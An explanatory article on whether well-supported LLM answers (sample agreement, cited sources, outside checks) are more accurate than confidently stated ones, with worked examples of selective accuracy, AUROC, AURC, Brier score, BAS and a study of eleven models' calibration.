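# Are AI systems' best-supported answers more accurate than their confident ones?

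## What separates a well-supported answer from a confident one?

Chatbots such as ChatGPT and Claude run on large language models, which are programs that learn to produce text from very large collections of it. Some of their answers to factual questions are false, and a false answer usually reads much like a true one. A reader who does not already know the facts can judge an answer by how sure the system sounds or by other support for it, such as a source that backs it or a test that it passes, but these can lead to different conclusions.

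Take the question "Who directed Fight Club?", an example that Keeling and Street (2024), in *On the attribution of confidence to large language models*, use throughout their discussion. The correct answer is David Fincher. Suppose that a chatbot with web search handles the question on four occasions, with these results:

| | High stated confidence | Low stated confidence |
|---|---|---|
| Supported | "David Fincher. I am 95% sure." The system has retrieved a page with the film's credits, and the page names Fincher. | "I think it was David Fincher, but I am only 40% sure." The system has retrieved the same page. |
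| Unsupported | "Quentin Tarantino. I am 95% sure." No retrieved page names Tarantino, and further attempts at the question bring up other names. | "Possibly Sofia Coppola, perhaps 20%." Nothing retrieved names Coppola, and further attempts bring up other names. |

The columns of the table differ in stated confidence, which is the degree of certainty a model reports for its answer. *A Systematic Evaluation of Black-Box Uncertainty Estimation Methods for Large Language Models* (2026) divides such reports into numerical ones ("95%") and linguistic ones, where the reader has to infer the confidence from hedges such as "I think". The stated confidence can change while the claim stays the same. In *Express Your Doubts*, Wagner and Abend (2025) discuss two answers about when a man named Mark Bils was born. Both give the same date in March 1958, but one states it flatly and the other adds "not sure".

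The rows differ in support, which is the evidence for an answer apart from the model's stated confidence. The credits page supports the name Fincher equally well whether the chatbot gives it 95% or 40% confidence. Support is also different from truth. If the unsupported answer at 95% had happened to name Fincher, it would have been true but still unsupported, and a supported answer can be false because a credits page can contain a mistake.

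A stated probability also doesn't show how much evidence supports it. *Same Answer, Different Future* (Li, Wu and colleagues, 2026) illustrates this with a coin of unknown bias. Two observers start with no view of the bias. One sees one head in two tosses and the other sees twenty heads in forty, so both should put the chance of heads at 50%. One more head should move the first observer to 60%, but the second, who has more evidence, only to about 51%.

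### How a language model arrives at an answer

A language model writes in tokens, which are words, pieces of words or punctuation marks. At each step it scores every token in a fixed vocabulary, typically tens or hundreds of thousands, and converts the scores into probabilities that add up to one. A token probability is the model's estimate of how likely that token is to come next, given the text so far. A procedure called the decoder selects one token and adds it to the text, and the model computes new probabilities for the next one. For the film question, the decoder might select "David" and then "Fincher".

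The model often picks each token at random, with more probable tokens picked more often, and this is the main reason why asking again can give a different answer. In a small worked example in *The Token Not Taken*, Hydari and Iqbal (2026) give four candidate tokens scores of 2.5, 1.35, 1.0 and −1.0. These correspond to probabilities of about 64%, 20%, 14% and 2%, so the model picks something other than the most probable token more than one time in three. A setting called temperature makes the probabilities more or less even. In this example, the top token's probability rises to 87% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 45% at 2. One unlucky pick can also determine the rest of the answer, since each token depends on those before it. After "Quentin", for example, "Tarantino" is very likely.

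Operators can turn off random sampling by setting the temperature to zero, which in practice makes the decoder always take the most probable token. Even then, the answers may vary. Servers process many users' requests together in batches, and as Hydari and Iqbal explain, the make-up of a batch can slightly change the rounding in the arithmetic, which is enough to swap two tokens that are almost tied. A chatbot with web search may also retrieve a different page when asked the same question again.

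### What can speak for an answer

For anyone who can see a model's token probabilities, the easiest kind of support to obtain is answer probability, the probability the model assigns to its answer. For an answer of several tokens, this is the product of the probabilities of each token given the ones before it. If "David" has a probability of 0.90 and "Fincher" has a probability of 0.95 after "David", then "David Fincher" has a probability of 0.90 × 0.95, or about 0.86. The hope is that, across a large amount of training text, the right name appears more consistently than any single wrong one, and that the model's probabilities reflect this.

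Long answers get tiny probabilities simply because they are long. Keeling and Street point out that fifty words with a probability of 0.8 each have a combined probability of about 0.000014. Researchers often correct for this by taking the geometric mean per token, which brings the fifty-word answer back to 0.8. Differences in wording are harder to correct for. "Fincher", "David Fincher" and "It was directed by David Fincher" make the same claim, but the probability is split among them, so researchers have to decide which strings count as the same answer before adding up their probabilities. Wagner and Abend ask where a string like "probably heads" would belong in such a sum.

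Agreement is the share of separately sampled answers to the same question that match a given answer. If a model names Fincher in 95 of 100 attempts, agreement for Fincher is 95%. If the attempts split into 40 for Fincher, 35 for Coppola and 25 for Tarantino, agreement for Fincher is 40%. Anyone who can ask the question several times can measure agreement, even without access to token probabilities. Terminology varies, and *An Analysis of Training-Free Self-Reported Confidence in Language Models* (2026) calls agreement alone a "support score", measured over three extra attempts.

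*From Approximation to Emergence* (2026), a textbook-style treatment of deep learning theory, gives the usual reason for trusting an answer that a model repeats across attempts. Several correct lines of reasoning can converge on one answer, while mistakes tend to scatter. This is plausible for arithmetic, where many routes lead to the same sum. It fails when the attempts share a misconception, because a model that has learned a false attribution can repeat it twenty times out of twenty. Agreement also depends on the sampling settings. A low temperature, or a decoder restricted to the few most probable tokens, will produce near-unanimity on almost any question, so an agreement rate means little without the settings used to produce it.

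An answer has source support when the retrieved or cited text, read on its own, backs it. *Measuring Attribution in Natural Language Generation Models* (Rashkin, Nikolaev and colleagues, 2021) gives an early formal version of this idea, a framework called "Attributable to Identified Sources" in which human annotators judge whether an underlying source supports what a model wrote. A link at the end of a sentence is not enough. An answer that names the director of Fight Club, for example, may link to a page about the film's soundtrack that never mentions a director. *Evaluating Commercial AI Chatbots as News Intermediaries* (2026) warns that the mere appearance of a citation can make an answer seem grounded when it is not.

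A page can also influence an answer without supporting it. *ContextCite* (2024) separates contributive attribution, which identifies the sources that caused a model to produce a statement, from corroborative attribution, which identifies the sources that support or imply it. If a model is asked who directed Fight Club, a retrieved article on Tarantino's films of the 1990s might make it more likely to answer "Tarantino", even if the article doesn't mention who directed Fight Club. A credits page might support the answer "Fincher" even though the model would have given that answer without it. Only corroborative attribution identifies source support. How strongly that support indicates that an answer is true depends on the source, since an answer can accurately repeat a page that is wrong.

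An outside check tests an answer without relying on the model's own assessment of it, for example by running a program or using software to check a formal proof line by line. There is little to run for the film question, but a few lines of code would settle "What is the thousandth prime number?" Asking the same model "Is this answer correct?" is not an outside check, however carefully the question is worded. Outside checks have the most direct connection to truth of any kind of support, but they cover only what is tested. A program can pass five test cases and fail a sixth. Proof-checking software can establish that a proof of a formal statement is valid, but someone still has to make sure that the statement expresses the original question.

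The remaining candidate is frequency in the training data, or how often the claim appears in the text the model learned from. *Calibration as a First-Class Criterion in LLM Evaluation* (Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense, 2026) treats the training data as the evidence behind a model's output and describes methods that try to trace an output back to the examples that influenced it most. Many independent reports that Fincher directed the film are a reason to believe it, but writers copy one another and leave out what everybody knows. Wagner and Abend note that people seldom write that a banana is yellow, so green bananas are overrepresented in the text. Frequency can also reflect popular error, and the same authors argue that a model should not give a flat Earth a probability of 10% merely because a tenth of the population believes in it.

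### Is answer probability support or confidence?

Answer probability is the hardest of these kinds of support to classify. It fits the definition of support because it doesn't rely on the model reporting how sure it is. But it comes from the same network that wrote the answer, and it measures how much weight the network gives that answer relative to the alternatives, which is close to what many people mean by confidence.

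Much of the literature calls an answer's support "confidence". Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense list token probabilities as one of three ways models express confidence, along with stated confidence and behaviour such as hedging or refusing to answer. Keeling and Street find that researchers use stated reports, agreement and output probabilities to measure a model's degree of belief, though they doubt that any of the three measures it reliably.

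Other researchers treat answer probability as reflecting the evidence behind the answer. Kumaran (2026), in *Reported Confidence in LLMs Tracks Commitment More Than Correctness*, describes it as an answer-evidence signal and stated confidence as a readout of the model's readiness to stand by its answer. Kumaran, Patraucean and colleagues (2026), in *The Computational Basis of Confidence in Large Language Models*, explain that this interpretation requires the scores behind the token probabilities to track an internal variable that encodes the evidence for one answer over another. If they do, the scores contain enough information, in principle, to work out the chance that the answer is right. If they also respond to irrelevant features, such as an option's position in a list, they reflect only a preference, even if that preference matches the correct answer fairly often.

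The same token probabilities can yield both a measure of support and a measure of confidence. *Truth in Contrast* (2026) compares the probability a model gives an answer under a condition that stands for truth with the probability it gives the same answer under a condition that stands for falsehood. The difference between the two log-probabilities is the "evidence" score. Adding the logarithm of the prior odds of truth to this score and converting the sum into a number between 0 and 1 gives the "confidence".

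Wagner and Abend reject the premise that an answer's probability estimates its chance of being true. Suppose a coin lands heads 60% of the time and a model has to predict the next toss. The model will be right most often if it always answers "heads", which means giving that answer a probability of 100% when the event has a probability of 60%. In their view, training a model to give the best response pushes answer probability away from the chance of being right, and the sound way to learn that chance is to have the model state it. *Are language models rational?* (2024) makes the related observation that token probabilities concern the next token and not the strength of a belief, but it looks for a way to derive degrees of belief from them.

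Whether answer probability is classed as support or as confidence affects what an experiment can show about the title question. Suppose that answer probability picks out true answers better than stated confidence does. Someone who classes it as support will count this result in favor of support, but someone who classes it as confidence will see only that one measure of confidence beat another, and will want to know how sources and outside checks perform before concluding anything about support. The same dispute applies to agreement, though to a lesser degree, because repeated sampling partly estimates answer probability from the model's outputs. It doesn't apply to source support or outside checks, because the text of a page and the result of a test don't depend on the model's preferences. Findings about answer probability are therefore best kept separate, so that readers can class them under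 whichever label they prefer.

### Who needs the distinction

Support and stated confidence can each be useful in two ways. Calibration is how closely a score matches the frequency of right answers. If a score is perfectly calibrated, 80% of the answers scored 80% are right. Discrimination is how well a score ranks right answers above wrong ones. Neither implies the other. A model that scores every answer 70% and is right 70% of the time is perfectly calibrated, as Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense note, but its scores don't help identify the wrong answers. A model that scores every right answer 99% and every wrong one 97% discriminates perfectly, but its scores for the wrong answers are far too high.

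A reader who has time to verify only a few claims in a long chatbot answer mainly needs discrimination, the ability to tell which claims are most likely to be false, in order to check those first. The reader can normally see only the text, with its stated confidence, hedges and perhaps citations, and not the token probabilities. If stated confidence is a poor guide, opening the cited pages or asking the question again in a new conversation is more useful than relying on tone.

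When an automated system must decide whether to withhold an answer, its operator can sample the question twenty times, read the token probabilities where the model's provider exposes them, or run any code in the answer before passing it on. Releasing only the highest-scoring answers requires scores that discriminate between right and wrong ones, and promising that nine in ten of the released answers will be right also requires calibration. Some systems can also look for more evidence. Li, Shung and Stadie (2026), in *Each Insufficient in Its Own Way*, argue that such a system needs a confidence, formed before it answers, that matches its chance of being correct given the evidence it has and changes whenever new evidence changes that chance.

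Managers who ask a model for advice may never have a correct answer to compare it with, in which case nobody can measure the model's calibration. In *Epistemic Warrant for LLM Recommendations*, Vardi and Sedoc (2026) propose testing how widely a recommendation holds up. Their procedure repeats the question, rewords it without changing the decision, adds reasonable detail to the situation, and then moves to broader or related situations. A recommendation gets no warrant if it changes when the question is merely repeated or reworded, and it gets the strongest grade if it survives every step. They distinguish warrant from both truth and stated confidence, since a model may confidently recommend one supplier and then switch to the other when the two are listed in reverse order.

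## How can support and confidence be compared as guides to accuracy?

To compare support with stated confidence, an evaluator needs a set of questions with reference answers, one answer from the model to each question, and two scores for each model answer, one for support and one for stated confidence. The evaluator marks the model's answers right or wrong, assuming for now that the reference answers are correct, and can then run three tests.

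In the trend test, the evaluator groups answers by how well supported they are and checks whether accuracy rises with support. If it doesn't, that kind of support is no guide to accuracy. Even when it does, accuracy may rise with stated confidence too, so the evaluator can't tell from this test which is the better guide.

The equal-coverage test compares support and confidence by using each score to select the same share of a system's answers, called the coverage. The evaluator keeps, say, the best-supported half of the answers, then the most confident half, and compares their accuracy. Coverage has to be equal because almost any useful score gives higher accuracy when it keeps fewer answers. *Selective Classification for Deep Neural Networks* (Geifman and El-Yaniv, 2017) reports a similar comparison for networks that label photographs. One score was the probability the network gave its chosen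 label. The other was how much the network's output varied when it was run repeatedly with random parts switched off. On ImageNet, a large collection of photographs, the error rate was 10% among the 60% of labels with the highest probability and more than 20% among the 60% with the least variation. On two collections of smaller images the scores did about equally well, so the better score on one set of questions may not be better on another.

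In the matched-confidence test, the evaluator takes answers with the same stated confidence and checks whether the better-supported ones are right more often. A support score that merely duplicated stated confidence would pass the trend test and tie in the equal-coverage test, but it would fail this one. Support may also lose to confidence at equal coverage but still separate right from wrong among equally confident answers, in which case the two together work better than confidence alone. Answers with exactly the same confidence are often scarce, so researchers tend to combine the scores and measure the improvement. *Operadic consistency* (2026), which proposes a new consistency signal for multi-step questions, reports how much better an existing confidence signal ranks right answers above wrong ones once the new signal is added.

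The two scores must also apply to the same answers. Estienne, Ernst and colleagues (2026) point out in *ECUASn* that when two systems give different answers, comparing how well their scores rank those answers is like comparing two systems on different datasets, since one set of answers may be easier to rank. An evaluator can easily make this mistake by testing agreement on the most common of twenty answers but stated confidence on the model's first answer. Agreement may then come out ahead because majority voting produced better answers, even if it is no better at distinguishing true answers from false ones.

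### Ten answers, ranked two ways

Suppose a model answers ten questions and gets six right. The table lists the answers from most to least confident and shows how each ranks by agreement across many attempts.

| Answer | A | B | C | D | E | F | G | H | I | J |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Right (1) or wrong (0) | 1 | 0 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 | 1 | 1 | 0 |
| Rank by stated confidence | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
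| Rank by agreement | 1 | 9 | 3 | 4 | 6 | 2 | 10 | 5 | 8 | 7 |

Read in order of agreement, the outcomes run 1, 1, 1, 0, 1, 1, 0, 1, 0, 0. Selective accuracy is the accuracy of the answers that remain after the system withholds the rest:

selective accuracy = right answers kept ÷ all answers kept

Geifman and El-Yaniv use selective risk, the error rate among the kept answers, which is the complement of selective accuracy. The following percentages come from computing selective accuracy for every possible number of kept answers.

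| Answers kept | 1 | 2 | 3 | 4 | 5 | 6 | 7 | 8 | 9 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| By stated confidence | 100 | 50 | 67 | 50 | 60 | 67 | 57 | 63 | 67 | 60 |
| By agreement | 100 | 100 | 100 | 75 | 80 | 83 | 71 | 75 | 67 | 60 |

At half coverage, the five most confident answers are 60% right and the five with the highest agreement are 80% right. The whole set is also 60% right, so withholding the less confident half does not improve accuracy. *Deep Neural Network Benchmarks for Selective Classification* (2024) describes both this fixed-coverage comparison and an alternative, which is to fix the error rate and compare coverage. With errors capped at 20%, an operator can keep six answers when ranking by agreement but only one when ranking by stated confidence.

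Agreement also passes the other two tests. Accuracy rises with agreement, from 40% for the five answers with the lowest agreement to 80% for the five with the highest. The matched-confidence test compares answers only within the more confident half (A to E) and within the less confident half (F to J). Each half has three right answers and two wrong ones, which makes six right–wrong pairs, and in five of those six the right answer has higher agreement.

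A single cutoff can flatter one score by luck, so researchers also use measures that cover the whole ranking. The most common is AUROC, the chance that a randomly chosen right answer scores higher than a randomly chosen wrong one:

AUROC = (pairs in which the right answer scores higher + ½ × tied pairs) ÷ (right answers × wrong answers)

Six right and four wrong answers make 24 pairs of one right and one wrong answer. When the answers are ranked by stated confidence, A outranks all four wrong answers, C outranks three, E and F two each, and H and I one each. That totals 13, so AUROC is 13/24, or 0.54, barely above the 0.5 expected from a random order. Ranking by agreement gives a total of 20 and an AUROC of 20/24, or 0.83.

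Another summary is the area under the risk-coverage curve, or AURC. The curve plots selective risk against coverage, and Geifman and El-Yaniv took it from earlier work by El-Yaniv and Wiener in 2010. For N answers without tied scores, *Aligning Language Models with Selective Prediction* (2026) gives the area as a plain average:

AURC = (1/N) × (R₁ + R₂ + … + R_N)

Here Rᵢ is the error rate among the i highest-scoring answers, and a lower AURC is better. In the example, stated confidence has an AURC of 0.36 and agreement 0.19, while a random order would average 0.40. Even a perfect ranking can't reach zero, because full coverage includes the wrong answers, and the minimum in this example is 0.11. *Bias-Reduced Uncertainty Estimation for Deep Neural Classifiers* (2018) therefore subtracts this minimum to get the excess AURC, which is 0.25 for stated confidence and 0.08 for agreement.

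AURC depends heavily on the top of the ranking. Zhou, Van Landeghem and colleagues (2024) show in *A Novel Characterization of the Population Area Under the Risk Coverage Curve* that it amounts to an error rate in which each error is weighted by its rank. With ten answers, an error in first place has about 29 times the weight of an error in last place, because it stays in the kept set at every coverage level. *Calibrating LLMs with Semantic-level Reward* (2026) also reports AUGRC, an alternative that is less sensitive to errors at the top of the ranking. It averages the share of all questions that the system both answers and gets wrong. In the example, AUGRC is 0.21 for stated confidence and 0.14 for agreement.

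AURC values are hard to compare across papers because papers calculate them differently. *Selective Prediction and Uncertainty-Aware Referral for Pap Smear Classification* (2026) starts its curve at a coverage of one answer instead of zero and rescales the result, which makes the values slightly larger. *Concurrent Criterion Validation of a Validity Screen for LLM Confidence Signals* (2026) plots accuracy instead of error, starting at 10% coverage, so a larger area is better.

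### Adding calibration

Every measure so far depends only on the order of the scores. Calibration depends on their values. Suppose the stated confidences in the example are about 90% for answers A to E and about 70% for F to J. Both groups are in fact 60% right. Expected calibration error, or ECE, is the average gap between score and accuracy, with each group weighted by its size:

ECE = Σₘ (nₘ/N) × |accuracyₘ − average scoreₘ|

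The gaps are 30 and 10 percentage points, so ECE is 0.20. Sanz-Guerrero and von der Wense warn that the result depends on how the evaluator groups the answers, a choice that researchers rarely justify in their papers. A model can also get a perfect ECE by giving every answer the same confidence. If the model in the example gave every answer a confidence of 0.6, its ECE would be zero, but its AUROC would be only 0.5.

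Calibration can also worsen while the ranking stays the same. If the five answers with the highest agreement get a score of 0.8 and the other five get 0.4, the scores match each group's accuracy, so ECE is zero. Halving the scores to 0.4 and 0.2 raises ECE to 0.30, but it doesn't change the order of the answers, so AUROC and selective accuracy at every coverage level stay the same.

The Brier score responds to both properties. It is the average squared difference between the score pᵢ and the outcome yᵢ, which is 1 for a right answer and 0 for a wrong one:

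Brier score = (1/N) × Σᵢ (pᵢ − yᵢ)²

Brier (1950), in *Verification of Forecasts Expressed in Terms of Probability*, proposed this score for weather forecasts, so that forecasters would have no reason to report anything but what they believed. In Brier's example, it rained on three of ten occasions. The ten forecasts scored 0.19, and a forecaster who said 30% every time would have scored 0.42. (Brier added the errors for "rain" and "no rain" together, so these figures are twice what the formula above would give.) Forecasters who state only 0% or 100% without the skill to justify it are, in Brier's words, "fooling nobody but" themselves. Brier also noted that calibration alone doesn't make forecasts useful, since the most useful ones are usually near 0% or 100%.

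In 1973 the meteorologist Allan Murphy split the Brier score into three parts, which Siegert, in *Simplifying and generalising Murphy's Brier score decomposition*, derives in a few lines. Group the answers by score. Let nₖ be the number of answers with score Pₖ, aₖ the share of them that are right, and ā the share of all answers that are right. Then:

Brier score = reliability − resolution + uncertainty

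reliability = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − Pₖ)²

resolution = Σₖ (nₖ/N) × (aₖ − ā)²

uncertainty = ā × (1 − ā)

Reliability penalizes poor calibration, so zero is best. Resolution measures discrimination and is larger when the groups differ more in accuracy. Uncertainty depends only on how many answers are right, so changing their scores does not affect it. Siegert's derivation replaces each score with the actual accuracy of its group. Reliability is how much this replacement improves the Brier score. Resolution is how much better the corrected scores then perform than giving every answer the overall accuracy as its score.

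| Scores for the ten answers | Reliability | Resolution | Uncertainty | Brier score |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.6 for every answer | 0 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.24 |
| Stated confidence, 0.9 and 0.7 | 0.05 | 0 | 0.24 | 0.29 |
| Agreement, 0.8 and 0.4 | 0 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.20 |
| Agreement, halved to 0.4 and 0.2 | 0.10 | 0.04 | 0.24 | 0.30 |

The halved agreement scores have a slightly worse Brier score than stated confidence, although they are much better at picking out the right answers. An evaluator who looked only at the Brier score would choose stated confidence, which is the wrong guide for an operator who needs to withhold answers. The meteorologists Zhu and Ebert note that statistical correction can always repair reliability but can't improve resolution, so it makes sense to recalibrate both scores on a separate set of questions before comparing their Brier scores. In the example, ideal corrections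 would improve the Brier score to 0.24 for stated confidence and 0.20 for agreement.

The split needs groups of a reasonable size. If all ten answers had different scores, each would form its own group with an accuracy of either 0% or 100%, and resolution would look perfect for any ranking. Groups that are too wide can hide discrimination. Stated confidence has zero resolution in the table because the evaluator looked only at two halves, but its AUROC of 0.54 shows slight discrimination within them.

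### How many errors does a comparison need?

The difference between 60% and 80% at half coverage is a single right answer. The AUROC gap of 7 pairs out of 24 is less solid than its size suggests, because those pairs reuse the same four wrong answers. Without one of them, answer B, which ranks second by confidence and ninth by agreement, AUROC would be 12/18 for stated confidence and 14/18 for agreement, and the gap would shrink from 0.29 to 0.11.

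Researchers usually express this kind of uncertainty with a paired bootstrap interval. A program draws ten answers at random from the original set, putting each one back before the next draw, so some answers can appear more than once and others not at all. Each answer keeps its outcome and both scores. The program then calculates the difference between the two methods on the new set, for example by keeping the top half under each score, and repeats the procedure many times. The middle 95% of the differences form the interval. *Operadic consistency* uses 2,000 repetitions. If the interval includes zero, the data are compatible with no difference. A draw with many hard questions lowers the accuracy of both methods, but most of that effect cancels out in the paired difference. Separate intervals for each method don't account for this cancellation, so they can overlap even when the paired difference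 is clear.

Ten answers are too few for a reliable bootstrap interval, but a standard large-sample formula gives a rough interval of −0.14 to 0.73 for the AUROC gap of 0.29.

A larger test helps less than its size suggests if the model is rarely wrong. Suppose a model answers 1,000 questions and makes 50 errors. Keeping the 800 most confident answers leaves 20 errors, for a selective accuracy of 97.5%, while keeping the 800 best-supported ones leaves 14, for 98.25%. If the two sets share 10 errors, the comparison depends on the other 14, of which 10 appear only in the confident set and 4 only in the supported set. Fourteen tosses of a fair coin give a split at least that uneven about 18% of the time. Adding easy questions that the model always gets right would enlarge the test but add little information about how well either score screens out errors. This is a particular problem when strong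 models are tested on familiar question sets.

Operators who want to promise a certain error rate also need to allow for luck in choosing the cutoff. Geifman and El-Yaniv choose it on one set of labeled examples and calculate an upper limit on the true error rate from the number of errors in that set. In one experiment with small photographs, they set a target of 1% error, with at most a 0.1% chance that the true error rate would exceed the calculated limit. On about 5,000 held-out images, the method kept 79% of the model's labels, and 0.92% of those were wrong.

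### Ties in coarse scores

Answers can tie on either measure, because models tend to state their confidence in round numbers and agreement over a few attempts can take only a few values. Suppose the evaluator in the example had sampled only four further attempts per question, and six answers scored 4 out of 4 while the other four scored 3 out of 4. Five of the six top-scoring answers are correct. To keep five answers, the evaluator would have to drop one of the six arbitrarily, and selective accuracy would be 100% if that were the incorrect answer and 80% if it were a correct one.

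AUROC also depends on how ties are handled. Software that breaks ties by the order of answers in a file could report anything from 15/24 to 23/24. Counting each tie as half a win, as in the formula above, gives 19/24.

Merdjanovska, Zaidan and Rücklé (2026), in *Evaluation Pitfalls and Sparsity Limitations in LLM-based Confidence Estimates for Classification*, asked the language model Qwen3-32B to classify sentences from film reviews and state its confidence. The model used only eight different confidence values over the whole dataset, and more than half of them were exactly 95%. When they withheld the least confident 23.6% of answers, the remaining answers were 97.9% accurate. To get past 98%, they had to withhold 39.7%, because no cutoff existed in between.

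Many researchers draw a straight line between such points when they calculate the area under an accuracy curve, which gives the score credit for cutoffs it doesn't have. By convention, the curve ends at 100% accuracy, where the system withholds every answer. In the ten-answer example with ties, a straight line from 83% accuracy at 60% coverage to that endpoint would imply 92% accuracy at 30% coverage. But choosing three of the six tied answers at random would still give 83% on average. Merdjanovska and colleagues recommend a stepped curve, which stays flat until the next real cutoff. When they switched from straight lines to steps, the average area for agreement over four samples fell from 0.808 to 0.683, and agreement dropped from first to last among five methods. The area for answer probability, which has hardly any ties, stayed at 0.723.

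Researchers who compare a coarse score with a fine one therefore have to report how they handled ties. They can also make stated confidence finer when token probabilities are available. Merdjanovska and colleagues replace the stated number with a probability-weighted average of the digits the model might have written. On the film reviews, this gave 630 distinct values instead of eight, and they could then reach 98% accuracy by withholding 28.1% of the answers.

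### Scoring the cost of acting on an answer

None of these measures takes account of what a wrong answer costs the person who relies on it. Estienne and colleagues trace the idea of including this cost to a 1957 paper by C. K. Chow on character recognition, and Chow (1970), in *On optimum recognition error and reject tradeoff*, worked out how error and rejection rates trade off under the best possible rule. As *Optimal strategies for reject option classifiers* summarizes the rule, a system should abstain when the expected cost of answering is higher than the cost of abstaining. Say a wrong answer costs 1, a right answer costs nothing, and withholding an answer costs γ. The system should then withhold any answer whose chance of being wrong is greater than γ. Its average cost is:

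cost = selective risk × coverage + γ × (1 − coverage)

If γ is 0.25 in the ten-answer example, the rule keeps every answer with a probability of at least 75%. With agreement scores of 0.8 and 0.4, it keeps the five answers scored 0.8, and the loss is 0.2 × 0.5 + 0.25 × 0.5, or 0.225. With stated confidences of 0.9 and 0.7, it keeps the five answers rated 0.9, but two of them are wrong and the loss is 0.325. Withholding all ten answers would give a loss of 0.25, so an operator who relied on these stated confidences would do worse than one who never used the model.

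The difficulty is that γ varies from one user to another and evaluators often don't know it. Two proposals from 2026 deal with this by averaging over many values. Estienne and colleagues object that AURC doesn't change when every score is inflated, as long as the order stays the same, although a user who reads the scores as probabilities will then accept too many answers. Their family of measures, ECUASₙ, averages the cost of following Chow's rule over all values of γ, and the number n determines which values count most. Wu, Gustafsson and colleagues (2026), in *BAS*, start from a user who accepts an answer only if its confidence is at least t. A right answer earns this user 1 point, an abstention earns 0, and a wrong answer loses t/(1 − t) points. At a threshold of 90%, one error cancels out nine right answers. Averaged over all thresholds from 0 to 1, an answer with confidence s contributes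 the following to the Behavioral Alignment Score, or BAS:

right answer: s

wrong answer: s + ln(1 − s)

If an answer's true chance of being right is p, its expected contribution to BAS is s + (1 − p) × ln(1 − s), which is highest when s equals p. A model therefore does best on average by stating its true chance of being right, as it does under the Brier score, but BAS penalizes confident errors more heavily. In the example, stated confidence has a BAS of 0.10 and agreement, scored at 0.8 and 0.4, has 0.29. If the model had given answer B 99.9% confidence instead of 90%, the BAS for stated confidence would drop to −0.35, while its Brier score would rise only from 0.29 to 0.31. Wu and colleagues construct a similar case with two models that rank six answers identically. The models have the same AURC, but the first has a BAS of 0.07 and the second −0.28, mainly because the second gave a wrong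 answer 99% confidence and the first gave it 90%.

BAS also penalizes overconfidence more than underconfidence. If two models each get one answer right and one wrong, a model that is 99.9% confident in both answers has the same Brier score as one that is 0.1% confident in both. But the confident model's BAS is about −2.45, while the cautious model's is almost zero. The difference makes sense if users of the cautious model just look for answers elsewhere.

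The two proposals are closely related. For open-ended questions, where the number of possible answers is very large, ECUAS₀ equals exactly 1 minus BAS. ECUAS₁ equals the error rate plus the Brier score. When support and stated confidence are scored on the same answers, the error rate is the same for both, so ECUAS₁ always ranks them in the same order as the Brier score. ECUAS₁ adds information when the answers differ, for example when agreement is paired with a majority vote, because it then reflects improvements in both the answers and the scores. ECUAS₀ and BAS add a severe penalty for confident errors whether or not the answers differ.

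The severity of that penalty is partly a matter of choice. A wrong answer with 100% confidence would have a BAS of minus infinity, so Wu and colleagues cap confidence at 99.99%, which limits the loss to about 8.2 points. A cap of 99.9999% would raise the maximum loss to about 12.8, and a few such answers can dominate the average for a whole test. Estienne and colleagues also accept that their measures may not suit a user who finds a cutoff by trial and error and doesn't need to read the scores as probabilities. For that user, selective accuracy at the chosen coverage is enough.

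Scoring that weighs the harm of wrong answers also puts some kinds of support at a disadvantage, because a page that backs an answer or a program that passes four tests out of five doesn't come with a probability of truth. The evaluator has to estimate one by checking how often answers to other questions with that kind of support turn out to be right. Stated confidence should be corrected in the same way, or the comparison will be biased toward support. Wu and colleagues correct it with isotonic regression, which adjusts the scores to match observed accuracy without reversing their order. For one model, 50 to 100 marked answers were enough to get most of the benefit. For another, Llama 3.3, the correction raised BAS on a set of short factual questions from −2.97 to 0.02. That removed nearly all the harm from overconfidence, but relying on the model's stated confidence was still hardly better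 for a user than never accepting an answer.

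## Are the answers that models state most confidently right more often?

Asking a model how sure it is is easy, and for many chatbot users the model's stated confidence is the only score available. What this score measures depends on how the evaluator asks for it.

The simplest way to measure a model's confidence is to ask for a number alongside its answer. In *Confidence Calibration in Large Language Models*, Michael, BenShushan and colleagues (2026) had models respond to true-or-false questions with brief reasoning, an answer and a probability between 0 and 1. For multiple-choice questions, they asked for a probability for every option, which also shows how the model distributes the remaining probability among the options it didn't choose.

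A model can also be asked for its confidence after an answer has been written. In another part of the same study, researchers gave the model a question and a finished answer, told it that the answer was its own, and asked only how likely the answer was to be right. The researchers had supplied the answers, so this version tests whether a model can spot errors in someone else's text. Evaluators can also ask before the model answers. *Position* (2026), a paper that argues for training models to be self-consistent, describes asking a model for its chance of success on a question and comparing this with its accuracy over repeated attempts. Such forecasts can be far off. In *Does a Frontier Large Language Model Know What It Can Solve?* (2026), Khaitan, Ortega and colleagues found that a model put its chance of settling a set of open conjectures at 62% on average and settled about 10% of them.

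An evaluator who asks for words such as "certain" or "likely" has to decide what probability each word stands for. Michael and colleagues had not planned a rule for this, so they dropped 54 responses in which models wrote things like "maybe" instead of an answer.

### Eleven models on six sets of questions

Michael and colleagues preregistered their study, committing to their main analyses in advance. They tested 11 models released in 2024 and 2025 by Anthropic, DeepSeek, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Five were reasoning models, which write out long working before they answer, and six were ordinary chat models. To keep the comparison fair, the researchers used only the questions that every model had answered in a readable form, about 6,300.

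On average, the models stated 88% confidence in their chosen answers and were right 79% of the time. The gap varied a great deal between question sets. These figures are averages over the 11 models:

| Question set | Questions | Mean stated confidence | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|
| SciQ (science) | 995 | 91% | 96% |
| SAT-EN (reading comprehension) | 173 | 82% | 94% |
| BoolQ (true-or-false trivia) | 2,503 | 92% | 82% |
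| LSAT-AR (logic puzzles) | 86 | 84% | 59% |
| LifeEval (age at death) | 751 | 61% | 53% |
| HaluEval (judging supplied answers) | 1,790 | 69% | 52% |

Weighted by the number of questions, the rows average 81% confidence and 72% accuracy. Both are lower than the paper's overall figures, but the gap is the same nine points. The 52% for HaluEval is the share of supplied answers that were true, so it doesn't measure the models' ability, which is reflected instead in their confidence in those answers. OpenAI's o3 averaged 54% confidence, close to the share that were true, while Claude Sonnet 4 averaged 96%, although nearly half the answers were false.

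Michael and colleagues grouped answers by stated confidence and found that accuracy rose strongly with confidence, so stated confidence passes the trend test. But this result comes from plots that pool several models, and some individual models' confidence varied little between answers. On BoolQ, Gemini 2.5 Pro had an average confidence of 99% and was right 85% of the time, so it must have given most of its wrong answers nearly the same confidence as its right ones.

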